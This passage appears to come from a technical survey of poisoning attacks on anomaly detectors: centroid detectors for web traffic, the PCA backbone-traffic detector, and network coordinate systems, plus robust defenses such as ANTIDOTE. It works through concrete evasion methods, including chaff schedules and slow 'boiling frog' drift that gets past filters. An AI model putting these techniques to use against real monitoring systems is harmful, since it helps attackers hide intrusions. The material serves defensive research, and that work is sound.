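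The limit ν/(1 − ν) does not depend on the window size *n*. A larger window only makes the center approach the limit more slowly, and the same limit applies to a detector that keeps all its data. The defender can therefore use a short memory without losing security if the attacker's target is beyond the limit, while a long memory only delays an attack on a target within it.

The limit applies to the center's average position. In a single run the center fluctuates around that average, and the fluctuations shrink as the window grows. Kloft and Laskov simulated an attacker who supplied 5 percent of the traffic against a window of 100,000 and found that the center followed the formula closely.

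### Cutting the attacker off when false alarms rise

The assumption that the detector accepts every harmless item is too favourable to the defender. When the sphere moves toward the target, some harmless items on the opposite side fall outside it. The detector discards these items, which would have pulled the centre back the most, so the attack can speed up.

Kloft and Laskov therefore added a limit α on the false positive rate (FPR). If the rate exceeds α, the detector treats this as an attack and goes back to a safe earlier state. The average displacement then stays below

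$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

For an attacker with 15 percent of the traffic, the earlier limit was 0.176 radii. With α at half a percent, the new limit is 0.182 radii, so the more realistic model raises the limit only slightly as long as the operator enforces a low α. The proof also requires harmless items to be spread symmetrically around the original centre along the line to the target. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that this can fail for some similarity measures.

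The operator has to know the FPR on unlabeled traffic. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough for a reliable estimate, and only then training on it. In their experiments, they measured the rate on requests they already took to be harmless. An operator without such a set would need someone to check alarms. An attacker might also use the limit to stop a detector from learning, by sending odd but harmless requests until the FPR exceeded α. Kloft and Laskov do not analyze attacks that work through false alarms.

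### Experiments on web traffic

For their experiments, Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 web requests over ten days at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute, and drew 2,950 at random as harmless data. For attacks they used 69 examples of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a collection of working exploits for testing security, and altered details such as web addresses to match the harmless requests. They ran the exploits on a virtual network and fed the results to their own detector, so no live system was involved.

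Their detector counted every sequence of three bytes in a request and scaled the counts so that length alone did not make a request look unusual. On clean data it separated exploits from harmless requests very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.987 for FPRs below 1 percent, on a scale where 1 is perfect. There are almost 17 million possible three-byte sequences, but about 250 combinations of them accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the requests. That is still enough dimensions for nearest-out to lose its advantage.

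In the first experiment the attacker sent all the traffic to a nearest-out detector with a window of 250 requests. Turning an ideal attack point into a real request is difficult, since there may be no byte string with exactly the required counts, and finding the closest one is computationally hard. Kloft and Laskov approximated it by joining pieces of harmless requests in the right proportions. A server ignores the body of certain requests, so the attacker can put these pieces there. The approximations roughly halved the speed of the attack compared with the average-out formula, but the attack worked for all 20 exploits. The attacker had to replace between 2 and 35 percent of the window, or about 5 to 90 requests.

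The numbers are so small because the exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii beyond the boundary. The first row of the table above shows that keeping all the data would hardly have helped at that distance.

For the attacker with limited traffic, Kloft and Laskov calculated the share needed for each exploit by setting ν/(1 − ν) equal to its distance beyond the boundary. The shares ranged from 5.5 percent to 15.2 percent. Five of the exploits needed less than 10 percent, and the other fifteen needed at least 13. They then simulated attacks with the nearest and the farthest exploit against an average-out detector:

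| Exploit | Distance beyond the boundary | Predicted share of traffic needed | Share at which the attack failed | Share at which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 radii | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 radii | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The theory closely matched the recorded traffic, though for only two exploits. Kloft and Laskov also measured how far the false positive rate rose from its initial 0.1 percent as the centre moved. They concluded that a limit of 0.5 percent on this rate would catch attacks without constantly interrupting normal learning.

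They suggest that needing 5 to 15 percent of the traffic could be a serious obstacle on a busy site, but it is not one on a small site. The Fraunhofer recording averages about 14,500 requests a day. If the detector learned from all of them, an attacker would reach 15.2 percent with about 2,600 requests a day, or one every 33 seconds. A single computer could send that many, so a defender of a small site would have to limit how much any one sender contributes to the training data.

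### Where the bounds stop applying

The limit ν/(1 − ν) assumes that the mean of the harmless traffic never changes, but a detector needs retraining only because that mean does change. If normal behavior drifts toward the target, the harmless items stop pulling the center back to its original place, and the drift helps the attacker. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes such a case for greenhouses and indoor farms, where an anomaly detector retrains regularly because plants grow and seasons change. An attacker could add small, slowly growing anomalies during these periods, and the legitimate drift would hide them. The paper presents a threat model without an experiment, and its detector is a neural network, but the same problem applies to a centroid detector.

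The bounds also assume that the first *n* items are clean. If they already contain poison aimed at the same target, the center starts closer to that target and the attacker needs fewer items. In the limited-traffic model, harmless traffic gradually removes this advantage, but the detector may accept the target before then. The bounds also assume a fixed radius. Kloft and Laskov defend this assumption by arguing that operators usually set the threshold by hand after looking at false alarms. They warn that a detector that learned its own radius, as many do, would let an attacker poison the radius too.

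Two of Kloft and Laskov's assumptions overstate the attacker's power, so a real attack may take more effort than the formulas predict. They assume that the attacker always knows the current center, which they think is realistic for someone who can read the same traffic. They also assume that the attacker can place an item at any point in the space, including points that no real request could produce.

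Finally, the results assume that distances between points stay fixed. Kloft and Laskov show that the formulas carry over to kernels, functions that compare items as if they lay in a richer space, because that space is also fixed in advance. Some newer detectors use a neural network to learn the space, so poison changes the distances as well as the center. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) reports attacks on detectors that measure how far a new file lies from the center of harmless files in a learned space. In the sphere model, more poison always brings the target closer to the center. In these attacks, more poison sometimes made the attack less successful, because the retrained network had to make room for the poisoned files and pushed the attacker's malware farther from the center.

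## Injected traffic against the PCA detector of a backbone network

Poisoning a centroid detector moves its mean. Other detectors learn which measurements tend to rise and fall together, and an attacker can mislead them by changing how much the data vary. *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) proposed the best-studied example, a detector for backbone networks. Researchers at Berkeley began publishing attacks on it in 2008, all simulated on recorded or synthetic traffic.

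### Flows and links

A backbone connects sites, called points of presence, where customers' traffic enters and leaves. Here a flow is all the traffic that enters at one site and leaves at another, not a single connection as it was for Polygraph. Abilene, a research backbone that connected American universities, had 12 sites in 2004 and therefore 12 × 12 = 144 flows, including those that enter and leave at the same site.

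An operator looking for a flood of traffic would like to watch the flows, but routers report only the total volume on each link. Abilene's 54 readings cover two directions for each of the 15 links between sites, plus one link in and one link out at each of the 12 sites. Flows and links are related by

$$X = F R^{\top}$$

*X* has one row per five-minute interval and one column per link, and *F* has one column per flow. *R* describes the routes, with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if flow *j* crosses link *i*, and a 0 otherwise. An Abilene flow crosses 4.5 links on average, so a flood in one flow adds the same volume to four or five columns of *X* at once. The flood may be hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic on any single link, but the combination of links it affects is unusual.

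### Normal and residual traffic

Lakhina and colleagues found that link traffic varies along far fewer dimensions than there are links, because a few large flows dominate it. To find those dimensions, PCA subtracts each link's mean and computes the direction, a set of 54 weights, along which the readings vary most. This direction is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. For Abilene, four components capture most of the variance.

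The detector treats whatever the first *K* components can express as normal traffic, and the rest as the residual. Let the columns of *V* be the *K* components, **c** the vector of link means, and **x** a new reading. The detector raises an alarm if

$$\left\| (I - VV^{\top})(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{c}) \right\|^2 > Q_\beta$$

The matrix *VV*ᵀ projects a reading onto the normal subspace, which the components span, and *I* − *VV*ᵀ leaves the remainder, called the residual. The left side is the squared length of the residual. The threshold *Q*_β, known as the Q-statistic, comes from the sizes of the residuals in training. If those residuals follow a normal distribution, a share β of ordinary readings should exceed the threshold.

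### A network with two links

Suppose a network has two links whose traffic varies independently, with variance 9 on link 1 and variance 1 on link 2. If the detector keeps one component, that component points along link 1, where the variance is larger, and the residual is link 2's deviation from its mean. With β at 1 percent, the threshold on the squared residual is about 6.6, so the detector accepts readings on link 2 within 2.6 of the mean. A flood of size 5 on link 2 gives a squared residual of 25 and sets off the alarm.

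If the attacker adds chaff to link 2 during training, independent of the other traffic, the component still points along link 1 as long as the chaff's variance stays below 8. Above 8, link 2 has the larger variance, and the component points along link 2 instead. The same flood of 5 then lies entirely in the normal subspace, and its squared residual drops from 25 to zero.

The threshold also rises, to about 60, because the residual is now the traffic on link 1, which has variance 9. A flood of 5 on link 1 would score 25 and also pass, but the detector missed floods on link 1 even before the attack, since link 1 was then the normal direction. Using more components would not help, since a second one would cover all the traffic and leave no residual. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports that adding components gives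 no useful protection on real traffic either.

### What the attacker can do

The attacker sends chaff along the same flow that the later flood will take, but cannot delay or discard other people's traffic. The attacker also cannot falsify the routers' reports, because false reports would disagree with those from neighboring sites. In the realistic schemes, Nelson also rules out sending chaff from many sites at once, although he expects it would make the attack stronger.

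"10 percent chaff" means the average traffic on the links along the target flow rises by 10 percent. This percentage is not a contamination rate, because the attacker changes existing readings rather than adding new ones.

### Three ways to choose the chaff

The uninformed attacker decides at random in each interval whether to add a fixed volume θ or nothing. The locally informed attacker, who can read the volume *x*ₛ(*t*) on the entry link, sends

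$$a(t) = \left(\max\{0,\; x_s(t) - \alpha\}\right)^{\theta}$$

where α is usually the link's mean traffic. Here θ is an exponent that sets the strength of the attack. The scheme is called Add-More-If-Bigger, since it adds nothing in quiet intervals and most in the busiest ones.

Timing matters because the attacker wants to increase the variance while sending as little traffic as possible. Suppose a link carries 2 units in half of the intervals and 6 in the other half, so its mean is 4 and its variance is 4. With α = 4 and θ = 2, Add-More-If-Bigger adds 4 units to each busy interval. The readings become 2 and 10, and the variance rises to 16. An uninformed attacker who adds 4 units to a random half of the intervals sends the same amount of chaff but raises the variance only to 8. The mean rises to 6 in both cases.

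The globally informed attacker can add chaff on any link, and would like to find the chaff that allows the largest possible flood to pass. That problem is hard to solve, because the components and the threshold both depend on the chaff. Nelson and his colleagues replaced it with a simpler one:

$$\max_{A}\; \left\| (\hat{X} + A) R_q \right\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t,n} |A_{t,n}| \le \theta, \quad A_{t,n} \ge 0$$

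Here *X̂* is the link traffic with its means subtracted, *A*_{t,n} is the chaff on link *n* in interval *t*, *R*_q is the column of *R* for the target flow, and θ now limits the total chaff. For each interval, the product sums the traffic on the links that the target flow crosses, and the attacker chooses *A* to make the resulting series as large as possible. The attacker does this by repeatedly taking a small step that increases the objective and then correcting *A* so that it meets the limits again.

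The solution puts chaff only on the links of the target flow, although it might seem better to inflate a very large flow that already dominates the components and then flood a smaller flow that shares some of its links. The solution also favors intervals in which the target's links are already busy, much as Add-More-If-Bigger does. The simplification assumes that traffic varies equally in all *K* normal directions and not at all in the others, which Nelson concedes is untrue of real networks. The results for this attacker therefore approximate the worst case and do not establish an upper limit.

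### One week of chaff on Abilene traffic

Nelson, Benjamin Rubinstein and other colleagues ran the main tests and published them in 2009. They used 24 weeks of Abilene traffic, recorded between March and September 2004, with 2,016 readings per week. They trained the detector on week 20, with or without chaff, and tested it on week 21. They chose these two weeks because the detector missed the fewest attacks on them.

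For the test, they replaced the volume of one flow in one five-minute interval with a fixed large value that Lakhina and colleagues had used to represent an anomaly, and recorded whether the detector raised an alarm. They repeated this for every flow in every interval, simulating 144 × 2,016 = 290,304 floods. Without chaff, the detector missed 3.67 percent of them.

Some of those misses follow from the geometry. Nelson measured how much the residual grows for each unit of traffic added to a flow. Over the 24 weeks, the median growth was above 1 for 99 percent of the flows, so a flood in one of them quickly becomes visible. The exceptions were the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, which lie close to the normal subspace, like link 1 in the example. An attacker could flood them without poisoning the detector.

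With 10 percent chaff, the locally informed attacker raised the false negative rate (FNR) to 28 percent, nearly eight times the clean rate. The globally informed attacker raised it to 38 percent, and to more than 90 percent with 30 percent chaff. The uninformed attacker was the least successful. In the group's first tests, published in 2008, Add-More-If-Bigger raised the FNR from 4 to 24 percent with 10 percent chaff, and 4 percent chaff was enough to double the clean rate.

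Nelson considers the locally informed scheme the best choice for a real attacker, partly because 30 percent extra traffic would probably attract attention. At an FNR of 28 percent, the detector still catches most floods. The rate also applies to single five-minute intervals, so a flood that lasts an hour has to go undetected in twelve consecutive intervals.

At 10 percent chaff, however, the detector's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was still close to 1 on some flows and much lower on others. An attacker who happens to need one of the badly affected flows therefore has a much better than average chance of evading detection.

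The ROC curves show whether the operator could recover by choosing a different threshold. For each amount of chaff, the group poisoned each of the 144 flows separately and averaged the curves of the 144 resulting models. At 10 percent chaff, the average curve was already much worse than the clean one. At 20 percent, it was the near-random curve mentioned earlier, and no threshold would make that detector useful. The group later built ANTIDOTE, a detector that replaces PCA and the Q-statistic with more robust methods.

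### Boiling the frog

Large amounts of chaff can look anomalous. In the two-link example, suppose the attacker sends bursts of chaff of size *s* on link 2 in a random half of the intervals. The bursts have a variance of *s*²/4, so the component turns only if *s* exceeds about 5.7. The clean detector accepts deviations of at most 2.6 on that link, so an operator who removes flagged intervals before training would discard bursts that large.

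A patient attacker can instead use the retraining. Each week's chaff increases the variance of the residual, which raises the threshold for the following week:

| Week | Size of the chaff bursts | Largest deviation accepted that week | Variance on link 2 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 9.1 |

After the fourth week, the variance on link 2 exceeds the variance of 9 on link 1, and the principal component turns toward link 2. The table omits the ordinary traffic on link 2, which would push some bursts over the limit, so a real attacker would have to proceed more slowly.

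Boiling Frog poisoning follows this plan with any of the three chaff schemes. The detector trains on clean data in the first week. In the second week the attacker adds an initial total volume of chaff *A*⁽¹⁾, and afterwards increases it by a constant factor κ each week:

$$A^{(t)} = \kappa A^{(t-1)}$$

When reporting the results, Nelson instead defines the growth rate as the weekly increase in average traffic on the attacked links. If the links normally carry 100 units and their traffic grows by 5 percent a week, the chaff is 5 units in the first week, about 10 in the second and about 16 in the third, so the chaff itself grows much faster than 5 percent a week. The results below use the growth in traffic.

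The group tested Add-More-If-Bigger chaff with weekly growth of 1, 2, 5 and 15 percent. After three weeks of poisoning, the FNR reached 50 percent at 5 percent growth and exceeded 70 percent at 15 percent growth. At 2 percent growth, it was above 50 percent after ten weeks. The detector rejected only about 5 percent of the chaff under the three slower schedules. Under the fastest schedule, it rejected a large share at first, but after about a month the model had changed so much that this share also dropped to about 5 percent.

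*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short paper on the same attack, reports that Boiling Frog poisoning greatly reduces the volume of chaff and only moderately lengthens the attack. Nelson compares it with a one-week attack, which needs about 18 percent chaff to reach an FNR of 50 percent. But three increases of 5 percent compound to nearly 16 percent, so by the third week the links carry almost as much extra traffic as in the one-week attack. The clearer advantage is that no single week differs much from the one before it. The group did not test whether an operator would notice traffic on a few links growing by 5 percent a week.

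### Why the multi-week traffic was synthetic

The two attacks are also hard to compare because the group used recorded traffic for the one-week tests and generated its own traffic for the multi-week tests. Normal traffic changed so much over the six months of Abilene recordings that a detector trained on one week often performed poorly on the next, even without poisoning. The recordings therefore gave no stable baseline for measuring the effect of slow poisoning.

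The group therefore fitted a model to each flow in week 20 and used it to generate many weeks of traffic. The model combined waves with periods from 1.5 hours to 7 days for the regular pattern, random noise for ordinary variation, and occasional larger jumps for harmless anomalies. They capped the traffic at the capacity of the Abilene links, which was 10 gigabits per second for all but one. Every generated week follows the same statistical pattern, so only the chaff causes drift from week to week.

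Nelson argues that stable traffic is the easiest case for PCA, and that a detector an attacker can poison there will also be vulnerable in harder conditions. That seems likely, but the figure of 50 percent in three weeks may not hold in those conditions. Natural drift could hide the chaff, or turn the components away from the target flow and undo some of the attacker's work. On a network as changeable as Abilene, the detector might also already miss enough floods to make poisoning unnecessary.

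### A detector that is fragile without an attacker

Other researchers had trouble with the detector before anyone attacked it. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, ran Lakhina and colleagues' code on a week of November 2005 traffic from Abilene and from Geant, a backbone that connects European research networks. They measured how evenly traffic was spread over addresses and ports, not its volume, and judged by hand whether the alarms were real. Their false positive rate is the share of alarms that were false, whereas elsewhere in this text it is the share of harmless items that set off an alarm.

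The share of false alarms depended heavily on the number of components *K*. When Geant traffic was grouped by the router where it entered, the share ranged from 3.1 to 15.8 percent as *K* varied between 2 and 6. When it was grouped by incoming link, raising *K* from 6 to 8 increased the share from 9.2 to 31.6 percent.

The usual rules for choosing *K* did not solve this. One rule keeps components until the traffic along one of them deviates from its mean by more than three standard deviations. It suggested keeping one component for the Abilene flows, although five worked best, and none for another grouping. Looking for the bend in a plot of the variance each component captures came closest, but it was usually off by one or two components, which can be enough to spoil the result.

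Ringberg and colleagues also found accidental poisoning. On November 15, 2005, outages left only two of Geant's 23 routers carrying any traffic for several fifteen-minute intervals. The drop was so large that it shaped the first few principal components, which the detector treats as normal traffic. Over 18 hours that included the outages, the detector flagged a router only eight times. In one outage, 75 of 77 incoming links carried nothing, but the detector flagged fewer than 13 percent of the links.

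Ringberg and colleagues recommend removing large anomalies before training, but warn that medium-sized ones could pass a coarse filter and still distort the model. A Boiling Frog attacker tries to produce anomalies of this kind. Ringberg and colleagues could not measure the false negative rate, because they examined only events that had set off an alarm.

Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May (2009), in *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, tested PCA on three weeks of traffic from one link of SWITCH, a Swiss internet provider, in which they had identified anomalies by hand. They applied PCA to 28 measurements and kept 8 components. To detect 90 percent of the anomalies in one type of traffic, they had to accept a false alarm rate of 49 percent. Without false alarms, they detected only 15 percent.

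Brauckhoff and colleagues blamed the PCA detector's problems on correlation over time. Traffic at 10:15 resembles traffic at 10:00, but PCA as Lakhina and colleagues used it considers only how measurements vary together at the same moment. The Q-statistic also relies on independent errors. Brauckhoff and colleagues rescaled the squared residual so that it should have averaged zero on the calibration data, but it averaged 10.58. After they removed the daily and weekly patterns and recentered the data, they detected more than 95 percent of anomalies with 22 percent false alarms. Their detector combines measurements of one link instead of readings from a whole network, so its error rates do not apply directly to the Abilene detector.

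In the Berkeley tests, the clean FNR of 3.67 percent came from the detector's two best weeks and from simulated floods of a single large size, so an operator with other traffic might start with a much worse detector. The increase from 3.67 to 28 percent is good evidence that chaff harms a PCA detector that works, but weaker evidence about how often PCA detectors work.

### The same trick on network coordinates

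Slow poisoning can also be used against systems that don't rely on PCA. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues applied it to network coordinate systems. These systems give every computer a virtual position, and the distance between two positions predicts the delay between the computers, even if they have never contacted each other. Azureus, a popular file-sharing program later renamed Vuze, used such a system.

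Each computer works out its position partly from what others report, so an attacker can mislead it with false reports. In 2007 two research groups showed that simple false reports disrupted several of these systems, and proposed filters that reject reports that look like outliers. Chan-Tin and colleagues studied how an attacker can get around such filters by making the false reports gradually less accurate.

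A filter might compare each report with recent ones and reject any jump of more than 10 milliseconds. An attacker who shifts the reported position by 5 milliseconds each time would pass every check and be 500 milliseconds from the true position after 100 reports. In Vivaldi, a widely used coordinate system that treats computers as if springs connected them, the false position also shifts the positions of honest computers. This attacker sends no extra traffic, but the filter fails for the same reason as the weekly retrained detector, which is that both judge new data against data they have already accepted.

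Seibert, Nita-Rotaru and colleagues later tried to detect frog-boiling in Vivaldi with decision trees and a support vector machine, supervised methods that need labeled examples of the attack for training.

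## Robust statistics as a defense for the PCA detector

Because variance averages squared deviations, a reading 10 units from the mean counts a hundred times as much as one 1 unit away, and a few large bursts of chaff can rotate one of PCA's components. ANTIDOTE, the replacement detector that Rubinstein and colleagues published with the attack, still uses a normal subspace and a residual, but it estimates the center of the data, the normal directions and the threshold differently.

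### Spread without squares

ANTIDOTE measures spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from the median. Suppose a network has two links, and over seven intervals their traffic differs from its usual level by these amounts:

| Interval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link 1 | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Link 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

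The median on link 2 is 0. The distances from it, in order of size, are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, so the MAD is 1. The MAD for link 1 is 3. Now an attacker adds 10 units of chaff to link 2 in interval 5, raising that reading from 2 to 12. The median is still 0, the distances are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 12, and the MAD is still 1. But the variance on link 2 rises from 1.7 to 19.7, well above link 1's 7.4, and the poisoned reading accounts for about 80 percent of the new variance.

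ANTIDOTE multiplies the MAD by about 1.48, which makes it match the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. The factor is the same in every direction, so it does not affect which direction ANTIDOTE chooses.

ANTIDOTE also replaces the mean with the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the readings. The mean minimizes the total squared distance, so a distant reading pulls it harder than a near one, but every reading pulls equally on the spatial median.

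### The PCA-GRID search

A standard matrix calculation finds the directions of greatest variance exactly. No efficient exact method exists for the MAD, so ANTIDOTE uses an approximation, PCA-GRID, which Croux, Filzmoser and Oliveira published in 2007. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the spatial median from every reading.
2. Take the first link as the provisional direction **w**.
3. Pick a link *j* and try a grid of evenly spaced angles φ between −90 and 90 degrees. Each angle gives a candidate direction cos φ · **w** + sin φ · **e**ⱼ, where **e**ⱼ is the direction of link *j* alone. Project the data onto each candidate, compute the MAD, and keep the direction with the largest value.
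4. Do this for every link in turn, then repeat the whole pass with half the range of angles, then a quarter, and so on.
5. Remove from the data everything that lies along the direction found, and search again until there are *K* directions.

In the two-link example, a coarse grid with steps of 45 degrees compares four directions:

| Direction | Variance, clean | Variance, with chaff | MAD, clean | MAD, with chaff |
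|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 3 | 3 |
| 45 degrees | 5.1 | 15.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| −45 degrees | 4.0 | 11.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Link 2 | 1.7 | 19.7 | 1 | 1 |

With chaff, link 2 has the largest variance, but link 1 still has the largest MAD. Nelson saw the same effect on Abilene traffic when a globally informed attacker added 35 percent chaff to one flow. The first component of ordinary PCA swung far toward the target flow, while the first direction of PCA-GRID turned only slightly.

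PCA-GRID's robustness comes from its measure of spread, not from the grid search. Nelson cites a proof by Li and Chen that a method of this type has the same breakdown point as its measure of spread, which is 50 percent for the MAD. He also tried several other search methods, and PCA-GRID resisted his attacks best. It is available in the statistics language R through a function that Fritz and Filzmoser document in *PCAgrid*.

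Other versions of robust PCA estimate the covariances (how each pair of measurements varies together) using a method that limits the influence of outliers, then compute the principal components as usual. *A Fast Iterative Robust Principal Component Analysis Method* (2025) is a recent example, designed for contaminated data in general rather than for deliberate attacks.

### A threshold that outliers cannot raise

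Nelson found that large residuals occurred more often than they would under the normal distribution that the Q-statistic assumes. The Q-statistic still gave a reasonable threshold with ordinary PCA, but with PCA-GRID it badly underestimated the spread, so the detector would have raised alarms on a lot of normal traffic.

ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal one, to the squared residuals from training. If the operator wants a share β of ordinary readings to exceed the threshold, it is

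$$Q = c + b \,\ln\frac{1}{2\beta}$$

Here *c* is the median of the squared residuals, and *b* is a measure of scale that ANTIDOTE computes from their MAD. For a Laplace distribution, *b* equals the MAD divided by ln 2 (about 0.69). Suppose the squared residuals are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. Their median is 4 and their MAD is 2, so *b* is about 2.9, and with β at 1 percent the threshold is about 15.3. If chaff turns the 9 into 900, the threshold is still 15.3. The Laplace distribution's heavy tails suit the traffic, but the resistance to poison comes from the median and the MAD, so a normal distribution fitted in the same way would also resist it.

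### One week of chaff

Nelson tested ANTIDOTE on the same Abilene weeks and simulated floods as the PCA detector. At any given amount of chaff, it missed about half as many floods as PCA. With 10 percent locally informed chaff, PCA missed 28 percent of floods, which puts ANTIDOTE at about 14 percent, still nearly four times PCA's miss rate on clean traffic.

The globally informed scheme was the strongest against PCA but the weakest against ANTIDOTE, because its chaff was close to optimal for raising variance, which ANTIDOTE does not rely on. The uninformed scheme kept its effect, because constant chaff in roughly half of the intervals splits the data into two groups of about equal size. If half of the readings on link 2 moved up by 10 units, the median would fall between the groups and every reading would lie about 5 units from it. The MAD would then be about 5, more than link 1's MAD of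 3. The damage on Abilene was still small compared with what the better-informed schemes did to PCA.

ANTIDOTE's advantage is clearer in the ROC curves. Its average curve stayed close to ideal at 10 percent chaff. Its average AUC was already higher than PCA's at 5 percent chaff, and the gap widened as chaff increased.

The average could have hidden flows on which ANTIDOTE did worse, so Nelson also compared the two detectors flow by flow at 10 percent chaff. ANTIDOTE had the higher AUC on most of the 144 flows, often by a wide margin. PCA did slightly better on some, but only where the poisoning had failed and both detectors had an AUC close to 1.

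With no chaff, ANTIDOTE had a slightly lower average AUC than PCA, a difference that Nelson considers insignificant. ANTIDOTE protects the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, which are open to floods even when the PCA detector is trained on clean data. A flood on either flow produces a large residual in PCA-GRID. Only traffic that both enters and leaves at Washington remained moderately exposed with both detectors.

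### Slow poisoning

Nelson also put ANTIDOTE through the Boiling Frog runs on synthetic traffic. The table sets its results beside PCA's.

| Weekly growth in traffic | PCA | ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 percent | FNR above 50 percent after ten weeks (at 2 percent growth) | FNR below 20 percent after ten weeks |
| 5 or 15 percent | FNR of 50 percent or more after three weeks, and rising | FNR peaks after a few weeks, then falls |
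| Chaff rejected | About 5 percent, except early in the fastest schedule | 9 to 10 percent under slow growth, most of it within weeks under fast growth |

ANTIDOTE's false negative rate (FNR) falls in the fast schedules because ANTIDOTE reverses the feedback that helps the attacker against PCA. Chaff barely turns the model, so the next week's larger bursts leave large residuals. The detector discards those bursts, and the model turns even less.

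Slow drift still works to some extent. Under the two slow schedules, ANTIDOTE's FNR kept rising, although it seemed to level off eventually. Growth of 2 percent a week increases traffic on the attacked links by about 22 percent after ten weeks, and the attacker then has less than a one in five chance of evading detection in each five-minute interval. These figures are averages over flows, so an attacker may do better on some flows.

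The synthetic traffic never drifts by itself, so tests on it also miss a drawback of ANTIDOTE. Suppose a new customer sends heavy traffic for two hours a day. The median all but disregards the readings from those hours because they are a small minority, so ANTIDOTE may keep flagging and discarding them. It would then raise more false alarms than PCA and adjust more slowly. Nelson's false alarm estimate on the recorded traffic would not have shown this either, since it leaves out harmless but unusual traffic.

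### Where the 50 percent guarantee ends

Without further assumptions, no estimator can tolerate corruption of more than half the data. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) notes that past that share, two different means can produce the same corrupted data. If half of the readings lie near 0 and the other half near 10, the operator cannot tell from the data which half is genuine.

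An attacker on a backbone can reach that limit more easily than the number suggests. The breakdown point is based on how many readings are bad, with the others left untouched, but someone who controls a flow can add a little chaff to most of the week's readings. In the example of seven clean readings on link 2, the attacker adds 2.1 units to the reading of 0, 1.1 to each of the two readings of 1, and 3.2 to the reading of 2. The readings are now −2, −1, −1, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 and 5.2, with a median of 2.1 and a MAD of 3.1, which is larger than link 1's. This attack takes 7.5 units of chaff across four of the seven intervals. Pushing link 2's variance above link 1's takes 5 units in one interval, so the robust measure increased the chaff needed by only half.

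This example uses a toy network and an attacker who knows every reading, so it does not show how much damage the attack would do on a real network. The chaff in the Abilene tests did much less damage to ANTIDOTE than the example suggests, but none of it was designed to raise a MAD. *On the adversarial robustness of robust estimators* (2018) studies the general case of an attacker who may alter every data point, and contrasts it with the usual assumption that some share of the data stays clean.

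Nelson listed the worst-case attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question in 2010, but he thought its robust estimators made it unlikely that any poisoning could ruin the detector completely. No attack designed for ANTIDOTE seems to have appeared since, and Joseph and colleagues still called it resilient to poisoning when they described it again in 2019. The closest later work, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (2019), derives the best way to change a data set, within a limited budget, so that ordinary PCA learns a subspace as far as possible from the true one. The evidence for ANTIDOTE's resilience thus comes from its own designers, who tested it with attacks they had built for a different detector.

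### Later detectors and later guarantees

Most later traffic detectors called robust PCA split the data into two parts. *Recovery of Low-Rank Plus Compressed Sparse Matrices* (2012) models the flows as a low-rank matrix (one that a few shared patterns can produce) plus a sparse matrix of anomalies, in which almost every entry is zero. The method estimates both matrices from the link readings. On 2008 traffic from Internet2, the successor to Abilene, it clearly outperformed the detector of Lakhina and colleagues, and it could identify several anomalous flows in the same interval. *In-network Sparsity-regularized Rank Minimization* (2012) distributes this kind of calculation across the routers. Its test added large spikes to a randomly chosen 1 percent of the entries.

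Random spikes are much easier to defend against than chaff. A week of chaff along one flow repeats the same pattern over time on every link the flow crosses, so it forms a matrix of rank one. If the attacker sends it in many intervals, that matrix is not sparse either. A method that splits the data into a low-rank part and a sparse part could well classify the chaff as normal traffic, and neither of the 2012 papers tests for that. *Bi-Level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data* (2021) applies the same split against deliberate poisoning of power readings from smart homes, but it also assumes that the attacker corrupts only a sparse part of the data.

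*Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2016) considers an attacker who poisons the training data of a supervised predictor. Its method first recovers the true subspace, then prunes the suspect items. The paper gives the exact conditions under which the recovery succeeds.

Theorists have since worked on guarantees against outliers of any kind. *RANSAC Revisited* (2025) seeks the subspace near which the clean points lie, with an error that depends on the ordinary noise and not on what the outliers look like. *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (2025) uses the fact that points near a subspace fit inside a thin ellipsoid, and claims the first rigorous worst-case guarantee for an algorithm whose running time stays manageable as the data grow. *Subspace Recovery in Winsorized PCA* (2025) analyzes a much simpler remedy, capping extreme values before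 ordinary PCA, and proves lower bounds on its breakdown point. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) proves a similar bound for a method that also protects the privacy of the people in the data. All of this work still measures contamination by how many of the points are bad, as the breakdown point does.

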